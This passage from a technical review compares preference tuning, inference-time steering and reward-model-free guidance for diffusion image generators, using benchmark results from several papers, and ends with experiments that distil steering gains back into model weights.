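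This average combines two very different results. For single objects, two objects, counting and colours, tuning adds at most 0.013 once a selector has 32 images to choose from. Zhang and Liu call this sharpening, meaning that the base model could already draw the right picture and training made it do so more often. For spatial relations, such as a cup to the left of an umbrella, tuning adds 0.31 even after selection, which they call unlocking.

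Attribute binding, or giving each object its own colour, falls in between. On ten of these prompts, all 32 of the base model's images were wrong, so selection alone solved none. The tuned model was right in 24% of single images, and for nine of the ten prompts it produced at least one correct image in 32, which raised the success rate with selection to 90%. This pattern is expected in theory when the base model rarely succeeds. It is somewhat exaggerated here because the prompts were chosen for the base model's failures, and the base model would probably solve a few with 32 new images.

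Flow-GRPO learns from groups of 24 images for one prompt. If the base model succeeds on a prompt 2% of the time, 62% of such groups contain no example of the right arrangement. Training can still make these rare images more common because all prompts share the same weights. If many relation prompts fail because the model largely ignores words like "left", successes on the easier ones can correct that weakness for all of them.

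The measurements support this account. On the 31 relation prompts that the base model never solved in 32 attempts, it drew both objects in 28% of a larger set of images, but arranged them as requested in only 5% of those. After training, the arrangement was right 98% of the time. The base model's earlier success on a relation prompt also made little difference to the result. Prompts it had solved 0, 1–2, 3–8 and 9–16 times reached success rates of 0.93, 0.91, 0.97 and 0.95 after training. On the other skills, the corresponding rates were 0.31, 0.44, 0.82 and 0.93, so the result depended heavily on how often the base model had solved the prompt.

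Selecting the best of 32 samples from the tuned model gave results at least as good as doing the same with the base model on every skill. Only one of the 553 prompts lost more than 0.1 in success rate. But the test measures correctness, so these results could stay the same even if the model lost much of its stylistic variety.

The experiment has no held-out score because it used the same judge to reward the model in training, select the images and score the results. The judge's mistakes therefore don't count as selection failures. For example, when prompted for a purple bear, the base model draws a purple toy, which the object detector rejects every time because it classifies the toy as a teddy bear. A selector in ordinary use would be less accurate than this one and would recover less of the gain.

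Diffusion-DPO may be closer to an early stage of this training. Zhang and Liu stopped a separate run after 14,000 images. At that point, selecting the better of two images from the base model was enough to match one image from the tuned model on every skill, and results on relation prompts had barely improved. Unlocking appeared only after training had used 44,000 to 78,000 images for relation prompts. The released DPO models likewise improve GenEval scores less than steering with two samples does.

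### Tuned and steered models side by side

More papers compare tuned models with steered ones than combine the two. *HyperAlign* (Xie, Guo and Gong, 2026) has one of the broadest comparisons, testing both kinds on the same prompts and reporting the time per image. The steering methods used HPSv2 as the reward, so PickScore, ImageReward and GenEval are held-out metrics for them. The results below are for a selection of methods on SD 1.5.

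| SD 1.5 | Seconds per image | HPSv2 | PickScore | ImageReward | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3 | 0.250 | 20.66 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 3 | 0.260 | 21.01 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Diffusion-KTO | 3 | 0.282 | 21.16 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| DanceGRPO | 3 | 0.293 | 21.15 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| FreeDoM (steering) | 120 | 0.278 | 21.16 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| ε-greedy search (steering) | 250 | 0.274 | 21.02 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
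| DyMO (steering) | 162 | 0.294 | 21.89 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

FreeDoM and DyMO follow the reward's gradient, while ε-greedy search tries different noises along the sampling path. All three beat Diffusion-DPO on every score in the table. This agrees with Singhal and colleagues' finding, though the reward and steering methods differ. The advantage over newer tuning methods is smaller. DyMO only ties with Diffusion-KTO on ImageReward and takes about fifty times as long. Two of the three people who wrote *HyperAlign* also developed DyMO.

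The same comparison included a fourth steering method, DAS, which combines resampling with reward gradients. It scored below the base model on every metric, with an ImageReward of −0.45. This was probably because of the settings used, since Kim and colleagues applied DAS to SD 1.5 with PickScore as the reward and saw ImageReward rise from 0.34 to 0.87.

On FLUX.1-dev the order reverses on the target reward, HPSv2. Best-of-20 raised it only from 0.307 to 0.311 and took 300 seconds, whereas DanceGRPO reached 0.353 in the usual 15. But DanceGRPO lowered the held-out scores, PickScore from 22.26 to 22.08 and CLIPScore from 0.265 to 0.234. The gain from best-of-20 is surprisingly small. On SD3, another flow-matching model, Zhang and colleagues gained 0.024 on HPSv2, about six times as much, with only ten images per prompt.

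The GenEval results for individual skills also show that gains on spatial relations depend on the reward. On SD 1.5, the base model and Diffusion-DPO both get 4% of the relation prompts right, and no steering method gets above 6%. On FLUX.1-dev, DanceGRPO scores 22% on relations and the base model 21%, although DanceGRPO's training reward combined HPSv2 with CLIPScore to improve the match with prompts. Flow-GRPO rose from 16% to 94%, but its reward checked relations explicitly and relations made up 41% of its training prompts, so there is little reason to expect a similar gain from ordinary preference tuning.

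*Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats much of the Singhal set-up with three random seeds. It introduces TRI-TSMC, which trains a small extra network to predict which half-finished samples will turn out well. With eight samples on SD 1.5, best-of-N reached an ImageReward of 0.945, Feynman-Kac steering 0.930 and TRI-TSMC 0.979. Feynman-Kac steering had a clear lead over best-of-N at four samples, but not here. The paper includes Diffusion-DPO only as a separate baseline, without steering.

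Kim and colleagues make a similar comparison with TDPO, a version of SD 1.5 tuned by reinforcement learning with safeguards against overfitting to the reward. TDPO improved the target reward only slightly, and their steering method improved it much more, but they did not steer the TDPO model. The human raters compared only steering methods, so their ratings provide no evidence about tuning.

The table shows how the designs differ. "Equal compute" means that the steered base and steered tuned models drew the same number of samples.

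| | Tuning methods | All four arms | Held-out score | Equal compute | Measure of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singhal and colleagues | DPO | Yes | GenEval, HPSv2 | Yes | None |
| Ma, Tong and colleagues | DPO | No steered base | None | Not applicable | None |
| Zhang and Liu | Flow-GRPO | Yes | None | Yes | 95% intervals |
| Xie and colleagues | DPO, SPO, KTO, GRPO and others | No steered tuned model | PickScore, ImageReward, GenEval | Not applicable | None |
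| TRI-TSMC | DPO | No steered tuned model | GenEval, HPSv2 | Not applicable | Three seeds |
| Kim and colleagues | TDPO | No steered tuned model | Scores other than the target | Not applicable | Three seeds |

No row of the table combines all four arms with a held-out score and a measure of uncertainty. Adding the missing arms for SD 1.5 and SDXL would take little work, because public DPO weights can be loaded into an existing steering program.

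Newer steering papers often leave out tuned models. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, steer only the standard versions of SD 1.5, SDXL and SD3 in their main experiments. Their results still hint that selection helps less when the starting model is better. On the HPD v2 test prompts, choosing the best of ten images by HPSv2 score raised ImageReward by 0.55 for SD 1.5, 0.28 for SDXL and 0.16 for SD3. VQAScore, which uses a vision-language model to check whether an image matches its prompt, rose by 6.6, 1.7 and 1.0 points respectively. However, the three models differ in much more than preference tuning, and the stronger ones are closer to the top of both scales.

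### Whether steering can replace tuning

A developer who has a good reward model and needs relatively few images has little reason to run Diffusion-DPO. Steering the base model gives higher scores, requires no training, and lets the developer change the reward whenever the task changes. Zhang and Liu argue that a reward good enough for training is also good enough for selecting images. They estimate that selecting from eight base images recovers 90% of Flow-GRPO's gain, which is much larger than Diffusion-DPO's, on the five skills other than spatial relations.

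Whether tuning or steering uses less compute depends on how many images are generated. Xie and colleagues put the training of Diffusion-DPO on SD 1.5 at 192 GPU-hours. Singhal and colleagues found that Feynman-Kac steering adds 5.7 seconds to each SD 1.5 image, so steering would use less compute in total up to about 120,000 images. DyMO adds 159 seconds per image, which lowers the limit to about 4,300. These limits are good only to an order of magnitude because the timings come from different GPUs. They also don't apply to someone who downloads weights that are already tuned, since that person spends no compute on tuning.

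The argument for replacing tuning with steering is weaker when no good selector exists. Flow-GRPO's reward was an automatic check with a definite answer, and the same check could select images later. Diffusion-DPO learns directly from people's choices, but using those choices at sampling time requires training a reward model on them, which adds its own errors. Part of steering's advantage on learned scores may therefore come from exploiting weaknesses that the scorers share. This is less likely to explain its lead on GenEval.

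Combining tuning and steering makes most sense when tuning enables the model to produce images that selection from the base model's samples can't find. The clearest example is spatial relations, where no practical number of draws from the base model matched one image from the Flow-GRPO model, and selection then raised the tuned model's success rate from 94% to 100%. The evidence for Diffusion-DPO is weaker because its GenEval gain is so small, but in the experiment of Singhal and colleagues the steered tuned model had the best held-out scores with the same sampling compute as the steered base model. For anyone already planning to steer SD 1.5 or SDXL, starting from the public DPO weights requires no extra compute and will probably help a little, provided that success isn't judged only by the steering reward.

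## Experiments that use the tuned model itself as the guide

Steering doesn't need a separate reward model if both the base and the tuned weights are available. The tuned model already encodes an implicit reward, so the sampler can push each image further in the direction that tuning moved it. At every step, the program runs both denoisers on the same noisy image and combines their predictions:

ε̂_guided = ε̂_ref + w · (ε̂_θ − ε̂_ref)

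Setting w to 0 gives the base model, setting it to 1 gives the tuned model, and values in between weaken the tuning. Values above 1 extrapolate past the tuned model, much as CFG extrapolates past the prediction with the prompt. *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance* (2025, published at ICML 2026) names the method Reinforcement Learning Guidance (RLG), although it also works on DPO-tuned models. Sampling takes about twice as long because each step runs two networks.

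### Why w acts like dividing beta by w

A denoiser's noise prediction is proportional to the gradient of the log-probability of the noisy image:

ε̂(xₜ) = −√(1 − aₜ) · ∇ log p(xₜ)

Subtracting the base model's prediction from the tuned model's gives

ε̂_θ − ε̂_ref = −√(1 − aₜ) · ∇ log( p_θ(xₜ) / p_ref(xₜ) )

The log-ratio on the right is the implicit reward at noise level t, divided by β. RLG is therefore gradient guidance that uses the implicit reward. It computes the gradient from two forward passes, so it doesn't need to backpropagate through a reward model.

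The guided prediction corresponds to the gradient of (1 − w) · log p_ref + w · log p_θ, which is the logarithm of p_ref¹⁻ʷ · p_θʷ. If tuning reached its optimum, p_θ is proportional to p_ref · exp(r/β), and substituting this gives

p_ref¹⁻ʷ · p_θʷ ∝ p_ref · exp(w r / β)

This is the optimum for a KL coefficient of β/w, so a model tuned with β = 3000 and sampled with w = 2.4 should behave like one tuned with β = 1250.

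The RLG paper checks this on a model that generates single numbers. In the base distribution, 70% of the numbers cluster near −2.5 and 30% near 2.5, and the reward is 0.1 times the number. With β = 0.3, the formula predicts that the share near 2.5 rises to about 70% at w = 1 and 93% at w = 2. The samples closely matched the predicted curves.

The equivalence holds only if the tuned model is the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective and a sampler that follows the mixed predictions draws from the mixed distribution. The RLG paper acknowledges that real models may meet neither condition. Diffusion-DPO training may be stopped before the model reaches the optimum, and Flow-GRPO's optimum doesn't have the form the equivalence requires, even in theory. RLG can still amplify the implicit reward of a model that falls short of the optimum, but that reward includes whatever the model learned wrongly.

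### Why mixed predictions miss the mixed distribution

The condition on sampling fails because the sampler works on noisy images. Sampling at noise level t requires the gradient for the mixed distribution after noise is added, but RLG supplies the gradient for a mixture of two distributions that already have noise added. These gradients differ because the order of mixing and adding noise changes the result.

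*Diffusion Blend* (Cheng, Doudi and colleagues, 2025) compares mixing with the exact correction for a tilted distribution, which here is the gradient of log E[exp(w r/β)]. If tuning was perfect, RLG instead uses the gradient of w · log E[exp(r/β)].

The example below shows the difference for β = 1 and w = 2, using two noisy images that are equally likely under the base model.

| Illustration | Possible final rewards | Correct weight, E[exp(2r)] | Weight from mixing, E[exp(r)]² |
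|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy image A | Always 1 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Noisy image B | 0 or 2, equally likely | 27.8 | 17.6 |

The correct distribution gives B more weight than A by 3.8 to 1, because B might still turn into an excellent picture. Mixing gives B more weight by only 2.4 to 1. When w is above 1, mixing always gives too little weight to noisy images with an uncertain outcome. When w is between 0 and 1, it gives them too much.

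The outcome is most uncertain in the early steps, which determine the image's layout. Near the end, the outcome is almost certain and the two formulas agree. The RLG paper uses this agreement to justify the method, but by then the earlier steps have already produced some layouts too often and others too rarely.

Mixing is exact if a change to the noisy image shifts the whole range of possible rewards without altering its shape. The test on single numbers was easy in this respect because it used a linear reward, which meets this condition within each cluster. Cheng and colleagues bound the error of the linear approximation behind mixing. The bound grows as the KL penalty shrinks, so extrapolating to a large w is riskier than interpolating.

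Resampling, as in Feynman-Kac steering, can correct this if each sample's weight accounts for how much error the mixed predictions have introduced. *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors* extends this to almost any combination of models, but tests it only on two-dimensional Gaussians and small models of handwritten digits. The method also has to track each model's log-probability along every path, which would add a lot of computation for a model the size of SDXL.

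Zhang and colleagues, whose step-level method combines models tuned on separate rewards, avoid the error by changing the objective. They credit each denoising step with how much it raises the base model's expected final reward. The optimum then depends on E[r], which scales exactly with w, so mixing is exact, but the target is no longer the tilted distribution. In the example, A and B are equally good under this objective because both have an expected reward of 1. The method also uses only positive weights that sum to one, while extrapolation gives the base model a negative weight.

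### What extrapolation adds to a tuned model

The most informative RLG results are on public checkpoints, because the gains come on top of tuning that others had already finished. The table shows the RLG paper's results for three of these checkpoints.

| | w | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5, Diffusion-DPO | 0 | 20.03 | −0.02 | 5.51 |
| | 1 | 20.39 | 0.20 | 5.61 |
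| | 2.4 | 20.56 | 0.32 | 5.64 |
| SDXL, SPO | 0 | 21.66 | 0.72 | 6.10 |
| | 1 | 22.69 | 1.12 | 6.42 |
| | 1.4 | 22.71 | 1.14 | 6.48 |
| SD3.5 Medium, Flow-GRPO | 0 | 21.75 | 0.99 | 5.97 |
| | 1 | 23.29 | 1.40 | 6.45 |
| | 2.2 | 23.58 | 1.39 | 6.64 |

On SD 1.5, extrapolating from w = 1 to w = 2.4 improves all three scores. The sampling used no scorer, and neither ImageReward nor the aesthetic predictor was trained on Pick-a-Pic, so the gains on those two scores are unlikely to come from exploiting them. The guided model wins against the ordinary DPO model 61% of the time on PickScore and 57% on ImageReward.

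The returns diminish as w increases, though. Tuning raised PickScore by 0.36 for the first unit of w. The next 1.4 units added 0.17, about a third of the 0.50 they would have added at the same rate. For ImageReward, the proportion is about 40%.

For SPO on SDXL, tuning raised PickScore by 1.03, and extrapolation added only 0.02 more. The experiments generated every image at 512 × 512 pixels, a quarter of SDXL's usual area, which may have affected this result. The SD3.5 model was trained with PickScore as its reward. Guidance raised its PickScore further, but ImageReward stayed flat.

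Extrapolation can also amplify the damage that tuning does. The RLG paper applied it to a version of SD3.5 Medium trained with Flow-GRPO to draw legible text. Accuracy here is 1 − (character edits needed to correct the text ÷ length of the text).

| w | Text accuracy | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.543 | 5.40 |
| 1 | 0.886 | 5.20 |
| 1.6 | 0.910 | 5.13 |
| 2.8 | 0.930 | 5.00 |

Guidance lowers the aesthetic score by 0.20, as much as the original tuning did, but raises accuracy by only 0.044, compared with 0.343 for tuning. The aesthetic score therefore falls nearly eight times as much for each point of accuracy gained, although the RLG paper describes this as an improvement without much effect on that score. A user who cares more about looks can choose w = 0.4 instead, which gives an accuracy of 0.785 and an aesthetic score of 5.28.

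On GenEval, the score of a model trained with Flow-GRPO for that benchmark rose from 93.2% at w = 1 to 94.4% at w = 1.4, then fell very slightly at w = 1.6. Both the text and GenEval results come from models trained by reinforcement learning on a precise reward, so they are weak evidence about DPO.

### Amplifying a lightly tuned guide

Jiang and colleagues use the same formula, which they call Preference-Guided Diffusion (PGD), but deliberately undertrain the guide. They tune it with DPO at a low learning rate and then amplify its effect, and the best values of w are often between 5 and 10. A guide that stays close to the base model has had less chance to overfit. Its predictions also respond almost linearly to the small change in weights, so amplifying the change should have fairly predictable effects.

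Their contrastive version, cPGD, replaces DPO training altogether. It fine-tunes one copy of the base model on winners and another on losers, for 500 steps each, and then samples with

ε̂_guided = ε̂_ref + w · (ε̂_win − ε̂_lose)

The two copies learn mostly the same things about the generators that made Pick-a-Pic, and most of this should cancel in the subtraction. Training never pushes the network away from an image, because the subtraction does that during sampling. Running three networks makes sampling take about three times as long.

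Jiang and colleagues also applied their guides to models that other researchers had already tuned, so their results cover all four arms. They apparently added the same weighted difference to the tuned model's prediction. The table gives the share of comparisons each model wins against the untuned base model, averaged over six scores and two sets of prompts.

| Starting model | No guidance | PGD | PGD, if gains added fully | cPGD | cPGD, if gains added fully |
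|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, base | 50.0% | 70.3% | | 70.8% | |
| SDXL, Diffusion-DPO | 65.2% | 74.8% | 82% | 71.2% | 82% |
| SDXL, MaPO | 60.8% | 73.6% | 79% | 71.9% | 79% |
| SDXL, SPO | 76.9% | 80.6% | 89% | 82.2% | 89% |
| SD 1.5, base | 50.0% | 63.7% | | 68.8% | |
| SD 1.5, Diffusion-DPO | 63.8% | 66.1% | 76% | 71.6% | 80% |
| SD 1.5, Diffusion-KTO | 69.9% | 73.4% | 80% | 70.6% | 84% |
| SD 1.5, SPO | 61.0% | 66.2% | 73% | 71.7% | 78% |

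The columns for full addition use log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Under the Bradley–Terry model, log-odds equal differences in reward, so independent gains should add. For SDXL, Diffusion-DPO's 65.2% is 0.63 in log-odds and PGD's 70.3% is 0.86. These sum to 1.49, which converts back to 82%. The result is only a rough guide because the percentages are averages over six scores.

All twelve combinations beat both the tuned model and the guided base model but fall at least five percentage points short of full addition, so the gains add only partially. The shortfall is too large and too consistent to be sampling error, which is at most about 1.4 points on these averages. Some of the improvements over the better single method are small enough to be sampling error. For example, cPGD reaches 71.2% on the DPO-tuned SDXL and 70.8% on the base.

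With PGD, starting from Diffusion-DPO instead of base SDXL adds 0.23 in log-odds, a little over a third of what DPO adds without PGD. Singhal and colleagues found less overlap when they combined DPO with steering by a separate reward model: the combined gain on held-out scores was almost the sum of the separate gains. The gains from DPO and PGD should overlap more because the guide and the DPO model were both trained on Pick-a-Pic.

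Two other results from the same experiments suggest that guidance adds more when it contributes something the tuning did not. Diffusion-NPO models what people reject and uses this to strengthen CFG. It wins only 54.1% of comparisons on base SDXL, but 70.0% when combined with Diffusion-DPO, slightly above the 69% expected if the two gains added fully. On CLIPScore, which measures how well images fit their prompts, SPO-tuned SDXL beats the base model for only 33% of the Pick-a-Pic prompts, and cPGD raises this to 54%. SPO trains the model mostly on details, so a guide trained on whole images can restore some of what that training misses.

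The guided models also used two or three times as much computation as the unguided ones. Neither Jiang and colleagues nor the RLG paper compares guidance with best-of-two or best-of-three sampling, which would take about as long. Both keep the CFG scale fixed, which isolates the effect of w but doesn't test whether raising the scale would also help. If tuning on Pick-a-Pic partly teaches a model to imitate stronger CFG, a higher CFG scale on the tuned model might achieve some of the same gain without a second network.

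Much of the benefit comes early in sampling, even though the approximation should be worst there. When Jiang and colleagues applied cPGD only to the first 10 of SDXL's 50 steps, the win rate on PickScore was 70.2% and sampling took 1.4 times as long as normal. Guiding all 50 steps raised the win rate to 79.1% but took three times as long as normal. The first 10 steps thus gave about 70% of the gain over a 50% win rate.

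### What happens when w is too high

In Jiang and colleagues' SDXL experiments, scores rose until w reached about 6 and then fell. At higher values, the images became less natural and eventually chaotic. Scores fell less at high w when the guide had been trained for fewer steps. In the eight-cluster toy experiment, too, a moderate w favoured the good clusters, but a very large w brought back the collapse seen with DPO.

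The RLG paper found a similar peak on a much simpler reward. It used a version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 trained with DDPO to make images that compress poorly. The compression ratio, where higher is better for this model, rose from 1.35 at w = 1 to 1.43 at w = 1.6, then fell to 1.37 at w = 3.

If the equivalence with β/w were exact, this could not happen, because a stronger tilt never lowers the mean reward. Either the model's implicit reward differs from the compression ratio it was meant to learn, or the sampler no longer follows the mixed distribution. The chaotic images suggest the problem is the sampler, because large extrapolations create noisy images unlike any the denoisers were trained on.

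Jiang and colleagues argue that reward hacking is uncommon in their setting, because all the preference scores rise and fall together as w changes. That agreement makes it less likely that guidance exploits a single scorer, but it doesn't rule out a weakness that several scorers share through CLIP.

### Comparing guidance with a smaller beta

If RLG only changes the effective β, retraining with a smaller β should give the same result. Manujith, Teoh and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this in *DeRaDiff*. They tuned SDXL separately at six values of β, then tried to reproduce each model by mixing the base model with just one of the tuned ones.

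At each step, each model gives a Gaussian distribution over the next noisy image. DeRaDiff derives its mixture by raising the two models' Gaussians to the powers 1 − w and w and multiplying them, which gives another Gaussian. When the two Gaussians have the same variance, the mean of the result is the weighted average of their means, so the method does the same thing as RLG.

The table shows five of the targets, all reproduced from the model tuned with β = 2000. The scores are averages over 500 prompts.

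| Target β | w | PickScore, retrained | PickScore, mixed | HPSv2, retrained | HPSv2, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4 | 0.2273 | 0.2243 | 0.2869 | 0.2852 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.2314 | 0.2296 | 0.2919 | 0.2918 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.2313 | 0.2313 | 0.2921 | 0.2921 |
| 5,000 | 0.4 | 0.2311 | 0.2312 | 0.2916 | 0.2911 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.2308 | 0.2305 | 0.2903 | 0.2897 |

Neither approach improves on the β = 2000 model by more than 0.0001. Retraining with β = 1000 leaves PickScore unchanged, while using guidance to reach the same effective β lowers it. At β = 500 both approaches make the scores worse, guidance more so than retraining. The poor result from retraining at 500 was not a fluke, because in additional runs with small β, PickScore rose consistently as β increased towards 1500.

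Manujith and colleagues suggest that extrapolation may fail because w > 1 can produce an invalid, negative variance. But in the case they analyse, the two models have equal variances and the weights sum to one, so the mixture keeps the same variance whatever w is. The approximation error and the unfamiliar noisy images are more plausible causes.

Mixing works better for weakening an overtuned model. Across all 15 pairs in which the target β was larger than the starting one, the mixed model's PickScore differed from the retrained model's by 0.00036 on average and by 0.0011 at most. The average means little by itself, because the retrained models with β from 1,000 to 10,000 differ by only 0.0006. The maximum is more useful because it implies that the overtuned β = 500 model, which scores 0.2273 unmixed, recovers to at least 0.2297 when mixed back towards the base model.

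On a smaller problem, Cheng and colleagues found closer agreement between the mixed model and retrained models. They tuned SD 1.5 to maximise ImageReward and tested it on 25 prompts about coloured objects, with 32 images per prompt. The mixed model's average reward closely followed that of models retrained at the corresponding strengths. Guidance above w = 1 sometimes corrected colours that the retrained model got wrong.

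They also mixed two models tuned on different rewards, ImageReward and the aesthetic score VILA. An equal mix scored 0.70 on ImageReward and 0.32 on VILA, close to the 0.75 and 0.34 of a model trained on both rewards. Averaging the two models' weights gave 0.38 and 0.04. Jiang and colleagues saw the opposite pattern when they scaled up a single small weight change. Weight arithmetic may work well only while the network stays close to the base model, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to settle this.

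### A new gain or a stronger dose

The evidence mostly suggests that RLG, which uses the tuned model itself as the guide, strengthens the existing tuning rather than adding a separate improvement, because its effect depends heavily on how far tuning had already gone. Extrapolation helps the released SD 1.5 DPO model, whose scores were still rising with w. It does almost nothing for SPO on SDXL, and it harms the SDXL model that Manujith and colleagues tuned at β = 2000, which was already near its peak.

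PGD is harder to explain this way. On SDXL, amplifying a lightly trained guide beats the released Diffusion-DPO model by an average of five percentage points. Jiang and colleagues also report that, for a given reward, PGD and cPGD keep more variety and stay closer to the base model's images, whereas more of the same tuning would normally reduce variety and move the images further from the base model's. They measured closeness with an FID computed from only 1,000 images, which is far too few for a reliable value, so the evidence on closeness is suggestive at best.

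Even so, the advantage doesn't seem to come from sampling, since scaling up the weight change worked better than guidance. Light training apparently produces a better direction, which scaling or guidance can then extend. The direction also transfers between networks. Without further training, an SDXL guide improved KOALA, a different model that shares SDXL's compressed image format.

Lowering β in ordinary DPO training probably wouldn't reproduce this. A smaller β doesn't stop the network from overfitting as it moves further from its base, and in experiments by Manujith and colleagues it eventually made the scores worse. Light training followed by amplification produces a large change without a long training run. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to train Diffusion-DPO at several values of β and several learning rates, then compare the best of these models with PGD on reward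 and variety. Jiang and colleagues used only one β for each base model.

Guidance still has a practical advantage over retraining, because a user can change w for each image. By Manujith and colleagues' figure, tuning SDXL once takes 336 GPU-hours. RLG adds roughly one extra generation per image, or 11.5 seconds by Singhal and colleagues' timing for SDXL, so one retraining run uses as much computation as applying RLG to about 100,000 images. A developer could also use guidance to find a promising strength and then retrain only at that strength. The results at β = 1000 suggest treating values of w above 1 with caution in such a search, because guidance can make stronger tuning look worse than it is.

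## Experiments that train steering gains back into the weights

Steering might improve a tuned model because it reaches results that no set of weights could produce unaided, or because the tuning run did not get all it could from the weights. If a developer can train a model to reproduce the steered results, the second explanation is right, and more or better training could have supplied the gain. The experiments below test this on base models, not DPO-tuned ones, so they show how much of a steering gain can be trained into the weights but not how much of it DPO already supplies.

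### Alternating search and training

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) present DAV in *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization*. The method alternates between searching for good images and training on them. Expectation-maximization is a standard procedure that alternates between estimating something hidden and refitting a model to the estimate. In DAV, the hidden things are the denoising paths that lead to high rewards.

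The search, or E-step, repeats the following at each noise level:

1. Shift the mean of the model's next denoising step along the reward gradient.
2. Draw four candidates for the next noisy image xₜ₋₁ from the shifted distribution.
3. Give each candidate a weight of exp(γᵗ⁻¹ · r(x̂₀) / α), times a factor that corrects for the shift in step 1.
4. Pick one candidate at random in proportion to the weights, and continue from it.

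With α = 0.005 and γ = 0.9, a candidate whose reward is 0.01 higher than another's gets 7.4 times the weight at the last of the 50 steps, but only 1.01 times the weight at the first. The reward therefore has little effect on the search while x̂₀ is still blurry.

Training (the M-step) raises the probability of every denoising step on the paths that the search found. This minimises KL(search ‖ model), the direction of KL divergence that tends to preserve variety. The next search starts from the updated model, so each round aims to tilt an already tilted distribution further. The basic method does not limit the resulting drift from the original model, but a variant, DAV-KL, penalises it.

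Lee and colleagues tuned SD 1.5 to raise the LAION aesthetic score, using 40 prompts about animals, 100 rounds and three random seeds. They compared DAV with the reinforcement-learning methods DDPO and TDPO, and with DRaFT, which trains the weights by following the reward gradient back through the denoiser. They also compared it with DAS, which steers the untuned model by resampling and reward gradients. They measured variety as the average LPIPS distance between images.

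| SD 1.5 | Aesthetic score (target) | ImageReward (held out) | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.40 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Base, steered with DAS | 7.22 | 1.07 | 0.65 |
| DDPO | 6.83 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| TDPO | 6.78 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| DRaFT | 7.22 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| DAV | 8.04 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| DAV, steered | 9.18 | 0.91 | 0.53 |
| DAV-KL | 6.99 | 1.13 | 0.58 |
| DAV-KL, steered | 8.66 | 1.14 | 0.58 |

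Without any search at sampling time, DAV scores higher on the target than the steered base model, and DAV-KL keeps 87% of the steering gain, so the weights can evidently hold a gain of this size. Training the gain into the weights reduces variety somewhat, whereas DAS does not. However, DAV loses less variety than the other three training methods and avoids their drop in ImageReward.

Repeating the search matters. Lee and colleagues report that, in one ablation, the aesthetic score did not rise when the model trained only on images the search had found from the original weights. A developer who runs a steering method once and fine-tunes on the saved results may therefore recover much less of the steering gain than the table suggests.

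DAV is also the only method in this section that its developers steered again after training. Steering the original model with DAS raises the aesthetic score by 1.82 and DAV alone raises it by 2.64, while the steered DAV model gains 3.78, or 85% of the sum. The figure for DAV-KL is 96%. These percentages are rough because the DAV models were steered with DAV's own search, not with DAS, and the table has no result for that search on the original model. More importantly, the second round of steering changed ImageReward by only −0.04 for DAV and +0.01 for DAV-KL, well within the variation between seeds. Steering the distilled model therefore improved only the score it targeted, among those the experiment measured, and left variety unchanged.

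The same method gave a more encouraging result on DNA sequences, where Lee and colleagues trained separate networks for the reward and the evaluation. Steering the tuned model raised the activity predicted by the evaluation network from 7.7 to about 9, and the score on an independent check of biological validity rose from 0.55 to about 0.9. The lack of a held-out gain on images may therefore come from the aesthetic score, which is computed without the prompt, rather than from distillation.

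### Distilling one guidance step

*On-Policy Self-Distillation in Diffusion Models* (2026) distils single steps of gradient guidance. Its method, DiffusionOPSD, generates images with a slowly updated copy of the model. At a low noise level, where x̂₀ already resembles the finished picture, the method moves x̂₀ a limited distance up the reward gradient to make a good target, and down the gradient to make a bad one. Training then pulls the model's prediction towards the good target and away from the bad one. The reward model is used only to make the targets, so the training update doesn't have to backpropagate through it.

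A control experiment confirms that the gain comes from the gradient. Training on these targets raised CLIPScore by 34% over the starting model, while training on targets moved equally far in random directions changed it by less than 4%.

The DiffusionOPSD team also trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore, CLIPScore and HPSv2.1 together. On ImageReward, which wasn't used in training, the tuned model scored 1.51, compared with 0.85 for the original model with CFG and 1.23 for DRaFT. The HPSv3 score rose from 2.7 to 12.8, but HPSv3 is the successor to HPSv2 and so is less independent of the training rewards. The experiment didn't test gradient guidance on the original model, so it can't show what share of a steering gain was retained in the weights. It does show that nudges of this kind accumulate in the weights and improve at least one score not used in training.

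Jiang and colleagues distilled cPGD's guidance by training a single network to predict the combined output of its three networks, which avoids running all three at every step. They then generated images from three fine-tuned models with the same prompts and random seeds, and counted how often each model's image scored highest. The distilled model's image scored highest most often on every reward model they tried.

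That result is weaker than it sounds, because a model can lead a three-way contest with just over a third of the wins. The contest also apparently left out undistilled cPGD, and only a comparison with it would show how much of the guidance gain remained after distillation. Jiang and colleagues did not report guiding the distilled model a second time. In principle, a network that matched the combined output exactly would keep the whole gain, along with the errors that come from mixing predictions. Training would also fix the guidance strength w, unless the network received w as an extra input.

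### Distilling a search over noise

For methods that optimise the starting noise, Eyring and colleagues give figures from which one can calculate the share kept. Their small network f corrects the starting noise z before it enters the frozen generator g. Training minimises

½ ‖f(z)‖² − r(g(z + f(z)))

The first term approximates the KL divergence between corrected and ordinary noise. The approximation holds while f changes only slowly with z, so the network starts with a correction of zero. By the data processing inequality, the divergence between the resulting images can't exceed the divergence between the noises, so the penalty also limits how far the images can drift.

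The network was trained on about 70,000 prompts for three fast generators. The reward combined ImageReward, HPSv2.1, PickScore and a CLIP score, the same combination that ReNO, a steering method, uses to optimise the noise for each image separately. GenEval was a held-out test.

| GenEval | Base | With noise network | Best-of-N | ReNO | Share of ReNO's gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD-Turbo | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 57% |
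| SANA-Sprint | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 45% |
| FLUX-schnell | 0.68 | 0.72 | | 0.76 | 50% |

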